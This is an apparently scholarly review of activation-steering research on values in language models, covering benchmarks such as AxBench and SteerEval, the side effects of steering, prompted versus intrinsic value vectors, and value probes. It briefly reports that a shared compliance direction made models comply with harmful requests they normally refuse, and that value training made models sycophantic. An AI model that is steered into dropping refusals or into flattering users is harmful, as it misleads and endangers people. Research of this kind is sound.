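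Most of these concepts are not values. The benchmark's examples include a landmark and code with syntax errors, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels tend to describe particular words and miss abstract ideas. A model can mention a bridge in a pasta recipe, but a recipe offers few occasions to express Security or Universalism. Values matter most when a user has to choose between options, and AxBench doesn't test which option a model recommends. Its ranking of methods is therefore weak evidence about values. Two of its other findings are more likely to apply to values, because Han and colleagues saw much the same with value vectors. AxBench found a gap between detecting a concept and steering with it, and stronger steering made answers less relevant with every method that has an adjustable strength.

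### Newer methods against prompting

By 2026, some activation methods had caught up with prompting on AxBench. Heyman and Vandeputte's A-PSR scored 0.871 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.120 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. But A-PSR learned from texts generated by a stronger model than the one it steered, an advantage that a prompted Gemma doesn't have. On Gemma-2-2B, its answers also expressed the concept more but were noticeably less relevant.

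Whether activation steering works better than prompting seems to depend on the type of target. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) introduces a method that beat the other activation methods in all 12 of its tests. Prompting still did better on AxBench, but the new method beat prompting on all three models for the Big Five personality traits, emotions and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Personality traits are closer to values than concepts such as bridges are, so these results are somewhat more encouraging for value vectors than the AxBench scores.

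Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench was unfair to sparse autoencoders because its feature labels were poor. They relabelled features using the tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the best matches. Steering with these features came close to LoRA's score on AxBench but not to prompting's. The comparison with LoRA is loose, because they tested concepts other than the original 500 and chose them partly for how well the features were likely to steer. They also suggest that prompting is an unfair baseline, because chat models are trained to follow instructions. That objection matters to a researcher studying how models represent concepts, but for a developer who wants a result, this training is a reason to use a prompt.

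### Autonomy and the word "self-authored"

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. Its benchmark, SteerEval, sets targets at three levels of detail. In one example, the first level is autonomy as opposed to dependency, which resembles Schwartz's Self-Direction. At the second level, the model must express autonomy by presenting decisions as the person's own, and at the third, it must use the word "self-authored".

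The scores below are for the personality targets, averaged over Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They combine expression of the target, relevance and fluency using the harmonic mean, on a scale from 0 to 4. RePS trains the steering vector on pairs of good and bad answers.

| Method | Broad target | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
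| Prompt | 2.74 | 3.02 | 3.28 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.17 | 3.43 | 3.49 |
| Difference in means | 2.82 | 3.05 | 0.07 |
| RePS | 2.90 | 3.31 | 1.23 |

On the two broader levels, both vectors slightly beat the plain prompt. But they used 70 training examples per target, and a prompt with only three examples beat them both. On exact wording, the difference in means did no better than not steering the model at all. This is unsurprising, since averaging over whole answers dilutes whatever distinguishes a single word. That dilution may also help explain the vectors' poor results on AxBench, where many concepts are about particular words.

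So a broad value such as Self-Direction is probably among the easier targets for a vector. Rules in a model specification are often closer to the third level, for example when they require a particular warning or forbid a phrase, and a prompt is the obvious choice for such rules. Each level of the personality set has only eight targets, so small differences between methods mean little.

### What the steered model loses

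A vector can score well on its target and still damage answers in ways the score doesn't measure. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods on AxBench-style concepts and also measured fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. The table shows changes on three of these measures for Gemma-2-2B, each on a scale from 0 to 2. The last two columns cover requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

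| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Relevance lost, other languages | Fluency lost, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Prompt from a fixed template | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

A-PSR expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt did, but lost over four times as much relevance. Yang and colleagues combined eleven of their side-effect measures with equal weight and found that no activation method, on either model, expressed the target more than prompting without also causing worse side effects overall. A developer who cares only about mathematics, for example, would weight the measures differently and might rank the methods differently.

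The steered model expressed the concept more and stayed closer to the request when a language model had expanded the concept into an instruction than when the concept was inserted into a fixed sentence. Studies that find prompting superior have often used expanded prompts, so their results are weaker evidence about a bare prompt such as "You value Stimulation".

On present evidence, a well-written prompt works better than a vector for eliciting a broad trait that the model does not refuse to express. Vectors are more useful for tasks that have no prompting equivalent, such as screening training data or adding the trait's vector during training so that the model does not learn the trait. Vectors also allow fine control over the trait's strength, though side effects generally grow as the strength increases.

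### Changes outside the target

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, mapped what else changes when a vector changes one behaviour. They made difference-in-means vectors for 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, refusal and taking the initiative, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Between 15 and 20 of the vectors in each model did not reliably change even their own behaviour, so the researchers steered only with the rest. They applied each one at five strengths, and a judge scored every answer for all 67 behaviours from 1 to 4. The side effect of one behaviour on another is

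effect = slope of the score as strength rises × width of the usable range of strengths

where the usable range ends at the point at which the text starts to break down.

A typical vector significantly changed 22 to 33 other behaviours. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, which is small but much larger than the change of about 0.007 points from random directions. A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in these effects, with longer explanations and more initiative at one end and terse answers at the other. Value vectors could have the same problem. If a vector for Stimulation mainly makes answers more elaborate, a judge could easily mistake the extra detail for enthusiasm. However, length alone explained at most 19% of the side effects.

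Side effects also depended on which of two behaviours was steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18 to 26% had opposite effects of this kind. The similarity between two vectors can't predict this asymmetry, because A is exactly as similar to B as B is to A. In Ong and colleagues' data, the best similarity measure explained no more than 23% of the variation in side effects. A vector's low similarity to the refusal direction, which developers have used as a safety check, did not indicate that steering with it would leave refusals unchanged.

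Some changes outside the target are legitimate. According to Schwartz's circle, for example, a vector for Stimulation should also lower Security. Ong and colleagues treat all such changes as side effects, and their study can't separate the changes a value implies from accidental ones.

They did find a way to predict many of the changes. They used ordinary, unsteered text to learn a map from activation differences at one layer to the corresponding differences four or five layers later. They then applied this map to a steering vector and used probes on the result to predict which behaviours would increase or decrease. For the side effects flagged as large, the predicted direction was right 68 to 78% of the time. A developer could use these predictions to decide which behaviours to test first, but they are wrong too often to replace the tests.

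## Values set by the prompt compared with values learned in training

Some of a vector's side effects may come from the examples used to build it. To get answers that express Stimulation, an experimenter can give a model a prompt such as "You value Stimulation", or collect answers that express it without being prompted to. Han and colleagues call the first kind prompted value expression and the second intrinsic value expression, because it comes from training alone. Earlier researchers had built vectors from one kind or the other, choosing mostly by intuition. Han and colleagues built vectors from both kinds, using the same questions, and compared them.

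A vector built by prompting a model to favour novelty reveals something about the model's own tendencies if the prompt acts on the same mechanisms that already make the model favour novelty. If the prompt works mainly by getting the model to follow instructions, the vector will measure obedience as well as the value.

### Two vectors for each value

The model answered the 26,334 user questions with an empty system prompt, and again with a value prompt drawn at random from the 500 wordings. After GPT-4o-mini had sorted both sets of answers into expressed and unexpressed, each value had two vectors, both differences in means:

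*v*_int = mean(unprompted, expressed) − mean(unprompted, unexpressed)

*v*_pr = mean(prompted, expressed) − mean(prompted, unexpressed)

Both averages in the second line come from answers written under a value prompt, so subtracting one from the other cancels anything the prompt adds to every answer. The difference still mixes the value with obedience to the prompt, because under "You value Stimulation", the answers that express Stimulation are also the ones in which the model followed the prompt.

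The answers used to compute the intrinsic vectors can differ in subject as well as in value. One user asked how to increase their salary, and the model's advice to negotiate and seek promotion counted as expressing Achievement. Another asked how to stop measuring their self-worth by productivity, and the answer counted as not expressing it. The intrinsic vector for Achievement may therefore partly encode talk about careers. The model was also doing what each user wanted, because the user's question still guides the answer when the system prompt is empty.

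### Removing the overlap

The two vectors for a value point in partly similar directions. To find out what each contributes by itself, Han and colleagues subtracted from each vector the part that lies along the other. For the intrinsic vector, the remainder is

*v*_int − [(*v*_int · *v*_pr) / (*v*_pr · *v*_pr)] *v*_pr

Suppose the intrinsic vector is (3, 1) and the prompted one is (2, 4). Their dot product is 3 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 10, and the prompted vector's dot product with itself is 20. To remove the prompted direction from the intrinsic vector, we subtract 10/20, or half, of the prompted vector, which leaves (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1). This remainder is at right angles to (2, 4). Removing the intrinsic direction from the prompted vector in the same way leaves (2, 4) − (3, 1) = (−1, 3).

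At a given layer, the removal shortens both vectors by the same proportion, which depends only on the angle between them. In the example, both keep 71% of their length. So if one remainder steers much better than the other, the share removed can't explain the difference. The vectors' original lengths may also differ, and the steering formula multiplies each vector by α without first making them equally long, so a longer vector changes the activations more at the same α.

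### Steering with the vectors and the remainders

The table shows how much each vector raised the score for its target value on the Portrait Values Questionnaire. The figures are averages over ten values and five languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean), although all the vectors came from English answers. Free-form scores run from 0 to 10. Steering strength was α = 4 for Qwen2.5-7B and α = 2 for Llama-3.1-8B.

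| Vector | Qwen, six-point questionnaire | Qwen, free-form | Llama, six-point questionnaire | Llama, free-form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 | +1.10 | +0.60 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 | +1.40 | +0.83 |
| Intrinsic, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 | +0.37 | +0.03 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 | +1.05 | +0.35 |

On the questionnaire, Qwen's prompted vectors kept about three quarters of their effect after the removal, while the intrinsic vectors kept about a quarter. The difference was largest in Korean, where what remained of the intrinsic vector lowered scores by 0.58, while what remained of the prompted vector worked as well as the whole vector. Han and colleagues conclude that prompted vectors contain additional information, which probably explains why they steer more strongly.

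When Qwen answered freely, the two kinds of vector performed almost equally well, and so did their remainders. In Chinese, the intrinsic remainder did better than the prompted one, at +0.63 against +0.20. The prompted vectors' advantage may therefore have more to do with picking a point on a scale than with expressing a value. This may be because two of the five value prompt templates already contain a top rating. If prompted vectors generally push answers towards the top of a scale, they would raise the scores for all ten values, which can't be detected by measuring the target value alone.

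Llama's free answers don't fit this explanation well, because the prompted remainder still had some effect on them and the intrinsic remainder had almost none. The finding that free answers close the gap is based on one model.

The ranking also depends on the steering strength, α. When Han and colleagues raised α from 2 to 4 on Llama, the average questionnaire gain from the whole prompted vectors fell from 1.40 to 0.27, below the intrinsic vectors' 0.70, while the gain from the prompted remainders rose to 1.41. The increase apparently pushed the whole prompted vectors past the useful range, which would happen at a lower α if these vectors are longer. Comparing the vectors at equal length, or at equal damage to the model's other abilities, would show more clearly which kind steers better.

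Outside the questionnaire, the intrinsic vectors sometimes steered the model as well as the prompted ones. MACHIAVELLI is a benchmark of text-based games that measures how often a player seeks power or breaks ethical rules. In these games, the intrinsic vector for Benevolence cut Qwen's power-seeking by 3.2% and its violations by 9.8%, compared with 3.1% and 7.5% for the prompted vector. For Power, the prompted vector had the larger effect, raising power-seeking by 11.3% and violations by 12.3%, compared with 6.6% and 9.0% for the intrinsic vector.

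### Neurons that serve both

A vector shows that a direction matters, but not which parts of the network produce it. Each layer of a transformer contains a block of neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Every neuron in it has a fixed output direction, and adds that direction to the residual stream in proportion to how active the neuron is:

change to the residual stream = Σ (activity of neuron *i*) × (output direction of neuron *i*)

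To find neurons whose output directions lie close to the plane containing a value's two vectors, Han and colleagues projected every output direction onto the plane and kept the 15% with the longest projections. They assigned a neuron to the shared, intrinsic or prompted group if its projection was within 30 degrees of that group's axis. The shared axis, found by singular value decomposition, is the direction in which the two vectors are jointly strongest. The intrinsic and prompted axes point in opposite directions along the line at right angles to it.

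If the intrinsic vector is (3, 1) and the prompted vector is (2, 4), the shared axis is about (0.64, 0.77). A neuron that writes (1, 1) is classified as shared, one that writes (1, −1) as intrinsic-unique, and one that writes (−1, 1) as prompted-unique. A neuron that writes (1, 0) falls between the axes and belongs to no group. The shared axis is closer to the prompted vector (13 degrees) than to the intrinsic one (32 degrees) because the prompted vector is longer. If prompted vectors also tend to be longer in real models, some of what the method classifies as shared will be mostly prompted.

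In Qwen2.5-7B, shared neurons outnumbered either the prompted-unique or the intrinsic-unique group at every cut-off the researchers tried. If projections pointed in random directions, each group would hold a sixth of the neurons, so an excess of shared neurons is evidence that prompted and intrinsic values share mechanisms. Multiplying the activity of the shared neurons by 7 raised questionnaire scores by 1.44 points on average, compared with 0.86 for the prompted-unique group and 0.39 for the intrinsic-unique group. On Llama, where the multiplier was 2, the order was the same but the gains were closer together (0.72, 0.64 and 0.47).

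The meaning of these neurons is much less clear. Han and colleagues ran 50,000 short excerpts of web text through the models, collected the ten that activated each neuron most, and asked GPT-4o-mini to describe what those ten had in common. The description was related to values for 8.7% of neurons under the strictest cut-off, which kept the top 1%, and for only 5.0% under the loosest, which kept the top 30%.

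The researchers describe shared neurons as representing a value's core meaning, intrinsic-unique neurons as responding to situations where the value tends to come up, and prompted-unique neurons as responding to its keywords. The list for Stimulation in Qwen2.5-7B supports only the description of prompted-unique neurons. The top prompted-unique neurons respond to intense action, thrilling experiences and enthusiasm about opportunities. The top shared neurons respond to cultural events and named people, software features, and the endings of stories. Conformity and Power have the same top three shared neurons, one of which responds to words such as "daily" and "monthly". A neuron can help push the residual stream in a value's direction without having a meaning that a reader would connect with that value.

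### The circle in the shared part

If the shared axes represent values, they should have some of the relations that Schwartz's theory predicts. When Han and colleagues reduced Qwen2.5-7B's ten shared axes to two dimensions, which preserved 72.5% of the variation, the values fell into clusters that roughly matched Schwartz's four groups. The axes for the difference between prompted and intrinsic vectors did not form these clusters.

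They measured the fit by rotating and scaling the points to match the theoretical circle as closely as possible. A perfect match gives an *R*² of 1.

| Model | Four groups, shared axes | Four groups, random directions | Ten values, shared axes | Ten values, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.707 | 0.558 | 0.294 | 0.231 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.643 | 0.532 | 0.254 | 0.247 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.595 | 0.532 | 0.244 | 0.239 |

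Random directions score above 0.5 on the four groups, because four points are easy to rotate into place. Only Qwen2.5-7B is clearly better than random on all ten values. For the other two models, the 95% intervals overlap those for random directions in both comparisons. On the ten values, all three models score higher than a version with shuffled value labels. So the shared part recovers the circle in one model, and the evidence from the other two is weak.

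### More varied wording

Steering with intrinsic vectors gave more varied answers than steering with prompted ones. In English, 65.4% of the three-token sequences in the intrinsic answers were distinct, compared with 61.9% in the prompted answers. The difference was much larger for the remainders, with 71.3% for the intrinsic remainder and 34.3% for the prompted one.

Longer texts repeat more, and after a correction for length the first gap almost disappears (0.552 against 0.547). The second gap remains, but it compares an effective vector with one that had little effect. The intrinsic remainder raised English questionnaire scores by only 0.23 points, so its answers may be varied because the model was writing much as it would have without steering. The low figure for the prompted remainder could also mean that steering had begun to damage the text. Answers written without steering give better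 evidence that value prompts slightly narrow a model's wording. In those answers, 79.2% of three-token sequences were distinct without a value prompt and 75.9% with one, at nearly the same average length.

To see where this comes from, Han and colleagues multiplied each vector by the matrix that turns a model's last activation into token probabilities. The result shows which tokens the vector makes more likely. For Stimulation, the prompted vector raises the probability of "adventure", "thrilling" and "exciting", while the intrinsic one raises that of "exciting", "magic", "discovery" and several single letters. The top tokens for the prompted remainders are even more concentrated on the value's name and its synonyms, in several languages. About 20% of them are not English, compared with 2% for the intrinsic vectors.

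Han and colleagues interpret the broader vocabulary of the intrinsic vectors as a sign that these vectors express values through a wider range of associations. Some of that vocabulary looks more like subject matter left over from the answers. The intrinsic remainder for Tradition favours "famous", "tourist", "romantic" and "picturesque", which suggests that many of the unprompted answers expressing Tradition were about travel.

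The prompted vectors' narrow vocabulary might also come from the prompts, since all 500 name the value. The researchers tested this with prompts that describe behaviour without naming the value. For Achievement, they told the model that it tends to seek out difficult tasks and set demanding objectives.

| Measure | Intrinsic | Prompt that names the value | Prompt that describes behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
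| Different three-token sequences | 63.7% | 53.1% | 62.6% |
| The same, corrected for length | 0.682 | 0.556 | 0.655 |
| Unpredictability of three-token sequences (entropy) | 9.82 | 9.31 | 9.57 |
| Spread of the vector's vocabulary, 0 to 1 | 0.313 | 0.141 | 0.159 |

The paper calls the improvement slight and concludes that narrow wording is a basic property of steering by instruction. That holds for the last row but not the others. Leaving out the value's name closed about 90% of the gap in the first row, almost 80% in the second and half in the third. A developer who wants natural-sounding answers from a prompt would do well to describe what the person does without using the word "Achievement".

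### A direction that all the value prompts share

Han and colleagues also subtracted each value's intrinsic vector from its prompted vector. If prompting only strengthened the value in question, the ten differences should have little in common. Instead, their average cosine similarity was 0.476, when unrelated directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions would have a similarity close to zero. For ten directions of equal length, this implies that about half of their squared length lies along their average:

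(1 + 9 × 0.476) / 10 = 0.53

By the researchers' own estimates, the average direction explains 48% to 68% of the variance. So roughly half of what prompting adds is the same whether the prompt names Stimulation or Tradition.

They suggest that this common direction represents general compliance with the system prompt, and they tested this idea on tasks unrelated to Schwartz's values. Adding the direction made models more likely to comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. In another test, the models translated English sentences into Spanish or French with instructions to refer to someone as a man or a woman. Adding the direction at the highest strength raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B followed the instruction from 40% to 45%, and Llama-3.1-8B from 46% to 52%.

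On precise formatting rules, the direction mostly did not help:

| Model | Rules followed, no steering | Strength 4 | Strength 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5% | 29.2% | 30.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.3% | 15.2% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.9% | 9.2% | 9.6% |

Han and colleagues explain this by saying that the direction can change how a model uses its abilities but can't give it new ones. Llama's results contradict this explanation. Without steering, Llama followed the punctuation rules 82% of the time, so it clearly had the ability, but at strength 8 it followed them only 38% of the time. Either the steering damaged Llama's output in general, or the direction represents something narrower than compliance, such as a readiness to take on the role a prompt describes. The second possibility would fit the value prompts, which all ask the model to answer as someone with particular priorities.

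The intrinsic vectors could also account for part of the similarity among the ten differences. If unprompted answers that express a value are usually personal advice, and those that don't are usually factual, every intrinsic vector will contain a component for giving advice. Subtracting the intrinsic vectors would then give all ten differences the same negative component. This can't be the whole explanation, because the direction affects refusals, but it may inflate the figure of 0.476.

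### Model size, the judge and other controls

Most of this evidence comes from models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. The smallest, Qwen2.5-1.5B, is a poor test because steering it mostly failed outside English. In Korean, for example, both kinds of vector lowered its questionnaire scores by about 1.6 points. Han and colleagues repeated the basic comparison on four more models, again averaging over five languages:

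| Model | Intrinsic | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | +0.66 | +1.07 |
| Qwen3-14B | +1.12 | +1.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.90 | +1.81 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.77 | +0.87 |

Prompted vectors led in all four, but the margin ranged from 0.08 to 0.91 points and had no clear relation to size. A model with 32 billion parameters is also far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the balance may differ in larger models. *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems* (2026) applied six kinds of prompt to eight models from three families and found that the large models' rankings of values were much easier to change than the small ones'. If prompts affect larger models more, the part of a vector that comes from the prompt may also be larger in those models.

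The labels are a smaller worry. GPT-4o-mini was given the question and the answer but not the system prompt, so it couldn't copy its label from the prompt. Answers that repeated the value's name could still have biased it, and prompted answers do this more often, although it was instructed to look beyond such phrases. The three people who checked its labels agreed well with one another (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.75), but their agreement with GPT-4o-mini is broken down only by value. Ruling out a bias towards prompted answers would require a breakdown by condition.

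Another control tested which part of an answer carries the value. In Qwen2.5-7B, vectors built from only the first five tokens of each answer had over 80% of the effect of vectors built from all the tokens, in both conditions. Vectors from the middle or final five tokens did much worse. In Llama, the intrinsic vector from the first five tokens had no useful effect. Models tend to accept or decline what a prompt asks at the start of an answer, so it would be worth checking whether the common direction in Qwen is also strongest there.

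### What a vector built with prompts measures

Suppose a developer builds a Stimulation vector with value prompts and uses it to check whether new training has made a model more adventurous. If the training only made the model follow system prompts more closely, the projection onto the vector could still rise, and the developer would wrongly report a change in values.

The same doubt applies to persona vectors, which also come from answers to explicit instructions. Han and colleagues compared their vectors with Anthropic's persona vector for altruism in Qwen2.5-7B. Its cosine similarity was 0.03 with the intrinsic vector for Power and 0.23 with the prompted one. Power is hardly an altruistic value, so the extra similarity probably comes from the way both vectors were made. This is a little surprising, because a persona vector is the difference between answers that obey opposite instructions,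 so the effect of obedience should cancel out. Perhaps it doesn't cancel completely because showing an unusual trait on instruction requires more of the model than avoiding it.

An experimenter could reduce the problem by building the vector from unprompted answers. The answers that express the value and those that don't could come from similar questions, so that their subject doesn't enter the vector. With prompted answers, the experimenter could calculate the direction shared by the vectors for several unrelated values and subtract it. The corrected Stimulation vector should still make advice more adventurous but should no longer affect refusals or translation instructions. The experimenter could also steer with the shared direction alone. If this raised questionnaire scores for whichever value was being tested, part of the +2.21 would have nothing to do with values.

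Unprompted answers may not measure a value in isolation either, because training on different values can have the same side effects. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior* (2026) fine-tuned models on subsets of preference data chosen to induce 15 different values. Whatever the value, the models used more human-like language about themselves and became more validating and sycophantic. Training on one value also brought out related and sometimes contrasting values. A vector built from such a model's unprompted answers could easily mix the value with a habit of agreeing with the user, although these are changes in behaviour and the activations behind them might differ from value to value.

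## Whether internal directions keep the meaning of value words

If a direction in a model's activations carries the meaning of "curiosity", it should work on texts quite unlike the ones it was built from. For example, it should respond to a story about children who spend hours deciphering a diary they found in an attic, even though the story never uses the word. Its relationships to the directions for other values should also roughly match how curiosity relates to those values, so it should be closer to the direction for openness than to the one for conformity.

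Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested in *BACH-V* whether directions learned from abstract text carry over to stories and decisions. (This is a different Zhang from the one who stress-tested model specifications.) In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi and colleagues compared the relations between directions with those in Schwartz's circle.

### Probes trained on definitions

BACH-V covers ten values: patriotism, equality, integrity, cooperation, individualism, discipline, curiosity, courage, satiety and rest. For each one, GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about the value and 400 that had nothing to do with it. Every sentence about patriotism had to contain the word, and one describes how patriotism unites diverse populations. An unrelated sentence describes wildflowers and children playing by a pond. The model under test then explained each sentence in up to 80 words, and these explanations became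 the training texts. (The paper's main text says that GPT-4o wrote the explanations, but its appendix prints one by Qwen3-8B.)

GPT-4o scored every word of the explanations from 0 to 6 for how strongly it brings the value to mind in that context. In one text, "patriotism" got 6, "nation" got 4 and "loyalty" got 3. The probe predicts these scores from the activation *a* that the model computes for each token:

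predicted score = max(0, *w* · *a* + *b*)

For example, if *w* = (1, −0.5) and *b* = −1, an activation of (5, 2) scores 3 and an activation of (1, 2) scores 0. Training finds the *w* and *b* that minimise the squared error, with a small penalty that keeps most entries of *w* near zero. Zhang and colleagues trained one probe per value and layer on 720 explanations and used the other 80 to choose the best layer, which was usually near the middle of the model. They used the same 80 texts to test the probe on abstract descriptions, so that result probably slightly overstates the probe's performance.

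### From definitions to stories and decisions

The researchers applied the probes, without retraining them, to two more kinds of text. The first was stories and other passages about concrete events, written by GPT-4o or taken from Wikipedia, Quora and CNN. The second was reasoning that the tested model wrote about a situation. They averaged the token scores over each text and compared the matched probe (such as the curiosity probe on texts about curiosity) with the nine others. The averages below come from the paper's matrices for Qwen3-8B, and the scale appears to run from 0 to 1.

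| Text | Matched probe | Other probes |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract descriptions | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Events | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Reasoning about decisions | 0.29 | 0.13 |

The matched probe scored about twice as high as the others on every kind of text. A stricter measure compares it only with the next-highest-scoring probe. That gap averaged between 20% and 32% of the matched probe's score in each of the six models, which came from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. But some gaps were small. On abstract texts about equality, the equality probe scored 0.34 and the cooperation probe 0.32.

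The result for events is the most informative because these texts look least like definitions. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how relevant each passage was to each value, and their ratings correlated with the matched probes' scores. The printed correlations for four of the models range from 0.49 (discipline in Qwen3-8B) to 0.93 (satiety in Mistral-7B). A probe trained on definitions of a value can therefore pick out stories that other models associate with that value. The probes may partly be recognizing words, since some of the stories mention the value in passing. For example, one describes a scientist whose work was "sustained not by courage" but by her ego.

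The result for decisions is weaker than it looks. Zhang and colleagues got the reasoning by asking the model to analyse a story "only from the perspective of human-value". The answers therefore discuss values in much the same abstract language as the training texts, which would explain why the probes scored them nearly as high as the definitions. A better test would use the reasoning a model gives when asked what to do.

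### Steering judgments and choices

Zhang and colleagues then added each probe's direction to the activations while the model read a text. For abstract texts and events, they asked the model whether the text was related to the value. For decisions, they gave it a dilemma with two options. In one, a friend is looking forward to a hike you planned together months ago, but you have just finished an exhausting week. Llama-3-8B chose to go on the hike when unsteered, but to ask to reschedule when steered towards rest.

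In all six models, stronger steering towards a value made the model more likely to call an event related to that value, or to choose the option that expressed it when making a decision. Steering away did the opposite. For abstract texts, the average probability of the answer "related" stayed near 50% at every steering strength. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that abstract values act as "stable anchors" that steering can't move.

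A simpler explanation is that the model was already nearly certain about each abstract text, so steering could barely change its judgments. Half of these texts discuss the value by name and the other half are about things like wildflowers, so the 50% is an average of judgments near 100% and judgments near 0%. For events and decisions, the researchers had removed the cases on which the unsteered model was too certain.

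*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) shows why this matters. In its experiments on personas, steering added a roughly constant amount to the log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), of the behaviour. The same addition has very different effects on the probability *p*, depending on where it starts:

| Starting probability of "related" | Log-odds raised by 1 | Log-odds raised by 2 |
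|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% |
| 50% | 73.1% | 88.1% |
| 99% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

Suppose half of the abstract texts start at 1% and half at 99%. Raising the log-odds by 1 moves their average from 50% to 51.2%, which would look like a flat line on a graph. The same increase moves an event that starts at 50% to 73.1%. We would therefore expect a flat line for the abstract texts even if steering affected abstract and concrete texts equally.

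Zhang and colleagues also noticed the extreme judgments, and suggested as an alternative that abstract texts lie in "safe regions" where steering has no visible effect. This is close to the explanation above, but the paper's abstract mentions only the anchors. Comparing changes in log-odds would help decide between the two explanations. So would testing borderline abstract texts, such as a sentence about fair play that the model must judge for equality. If steering changed the model's judgments of borderline sentences as much as its judgments of borderline stories, there would be no reason to think that abstract values are special.

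The question put to the model is also a poor test of whether steering changed its interpretation of a value. For example, steering might make the model's concept of patriotism more about loyalty and less about shared history, but the model would still answer that a text about patriotism is related to patriotism.

The shifts on events and decisions could also occur because a direction merely makes the model more inclined to answer "A" or "Yes". In the dilemmas GPT-4o wrote, the option that expresses the value was always meant to be option A, and for events the answer that counts is always "Yes", so such a direction would produce the same graphs. In one case that supports this suspicion, Mistral-7B had to judge whether an assistant's refusal to give a user detailed figures on how drugs affect dopamine was reasonable. It answered "Unknown" without steering and "Yes" when steered towards curiosity,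 although a curious reader would presumably have less patience with the refusal.

This would be easy to check by labeling the option that expresses the value B in half of the dilemmas, and by steering with the probe for an unrelated value. If the satiety probe made the model choose the curious option as often as the curiosity probe did, the effect would have little to do with curiosity.

### One value or values in general

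*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) runs this kind of check on moral theories. A Kantian judges an act by the rule it follows, and a utilitarian judges it by the welfare it produces. Both might refuse to deceive a friend, but for different reasons, so a vector for one theory should bring out that theory's reasons more than the other's.

They built a vector for each theory by comparing activations under an instruction to apply it with activations under a neutral instruction. They steered three models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, on moral dilemmas that had played no part in building the vectors. An LLM judge scored every answer from 0 to 1 for its use of each theory. The measure for a target theory is

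specificity = target's score with its own vector − target's score with the competing vector

Suppose the Kantian vector raises the Kantian score from 0.20 to 0.30, but the utilitarian vector raises the same score to 0.29. The specificity is then only 0.01, so the Kantian vector's increase is not enough to show success.

The real results were similar to this example. A prompt that named one theory raised that theory's score and lowered the other's, and the two changes differed by 0.75 to 1 point. The two vectors moved both scores alike, and their effects differed by at most a few hundredths of a point. At the lower of two strengths, the vectors produced word-for-word identical answers in a fifth to more than half of cases, depending on the model.

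The vectors were interchangeable because they were nearly identical. The part that distinguishes the two theories made up only 5 to 8% of each vector's squared length. Most of the rest matched the effect of a general instruction to apply some ethical framework. The same procedure produced vectors for optimistic and pessimistic tones that did push answers in different directions, so the method doesn't always fail this way.

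The probes in BACH-V have a similar weakness, because their training compares text about a value with text about flowers and ponds. The two kinds of text differ in the particular value, but also in abstract moral language generally. Mismatched probes scored about half as high as matched ones, which suggests that the probes have something like this general language in common. The matched probes still scored higher on events, so they carry some information about the particular value. It is unknown whether steering with them depends on that information.

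### The circle as a set of predictions

A competitor for each value is one standard of comparison. Schwartz's theory provides a more detailed one, because it predicts how similar any two values should be. Abootorabi and colleagues used a version with 20 values, which is the later list of 19 plus one for objectivity. They placed the values at equal distances around the circle, so each step is 360° / 20 = 18°. The predicted similarity between two values that are *k* steps apart by the shorter route is

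*T* = cos(*k* × 18°)

Hedonism is one step from Stimulation, so the prediction for that pair is cos 18° = 0.95. Face (concern for one's public image) is five steps from Stimulation, and cos 90° = 0, so the two should be unrelated. The interpersonal form of Conformity (not upsetting people) is ten steps from Stimulation, on the opposite side, and cos 180° = −1. Twenty values give 190 such pairs.

To compare a model with these predictions, the researchers collected 26,428 examples, each with a question, an answer that appeals to a value and a neutral answer that does not. About 97% come from a collection of real arguments on politics, religion and other subjects, in which crowdworkers had labelled the values. The rest come from psychological questionnaires. A language model wrote nearly all the neutral answers, and a manual check of 100 generated answers found 89 valid. Each steering method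 built one vector per value from a sample of 200 examples.

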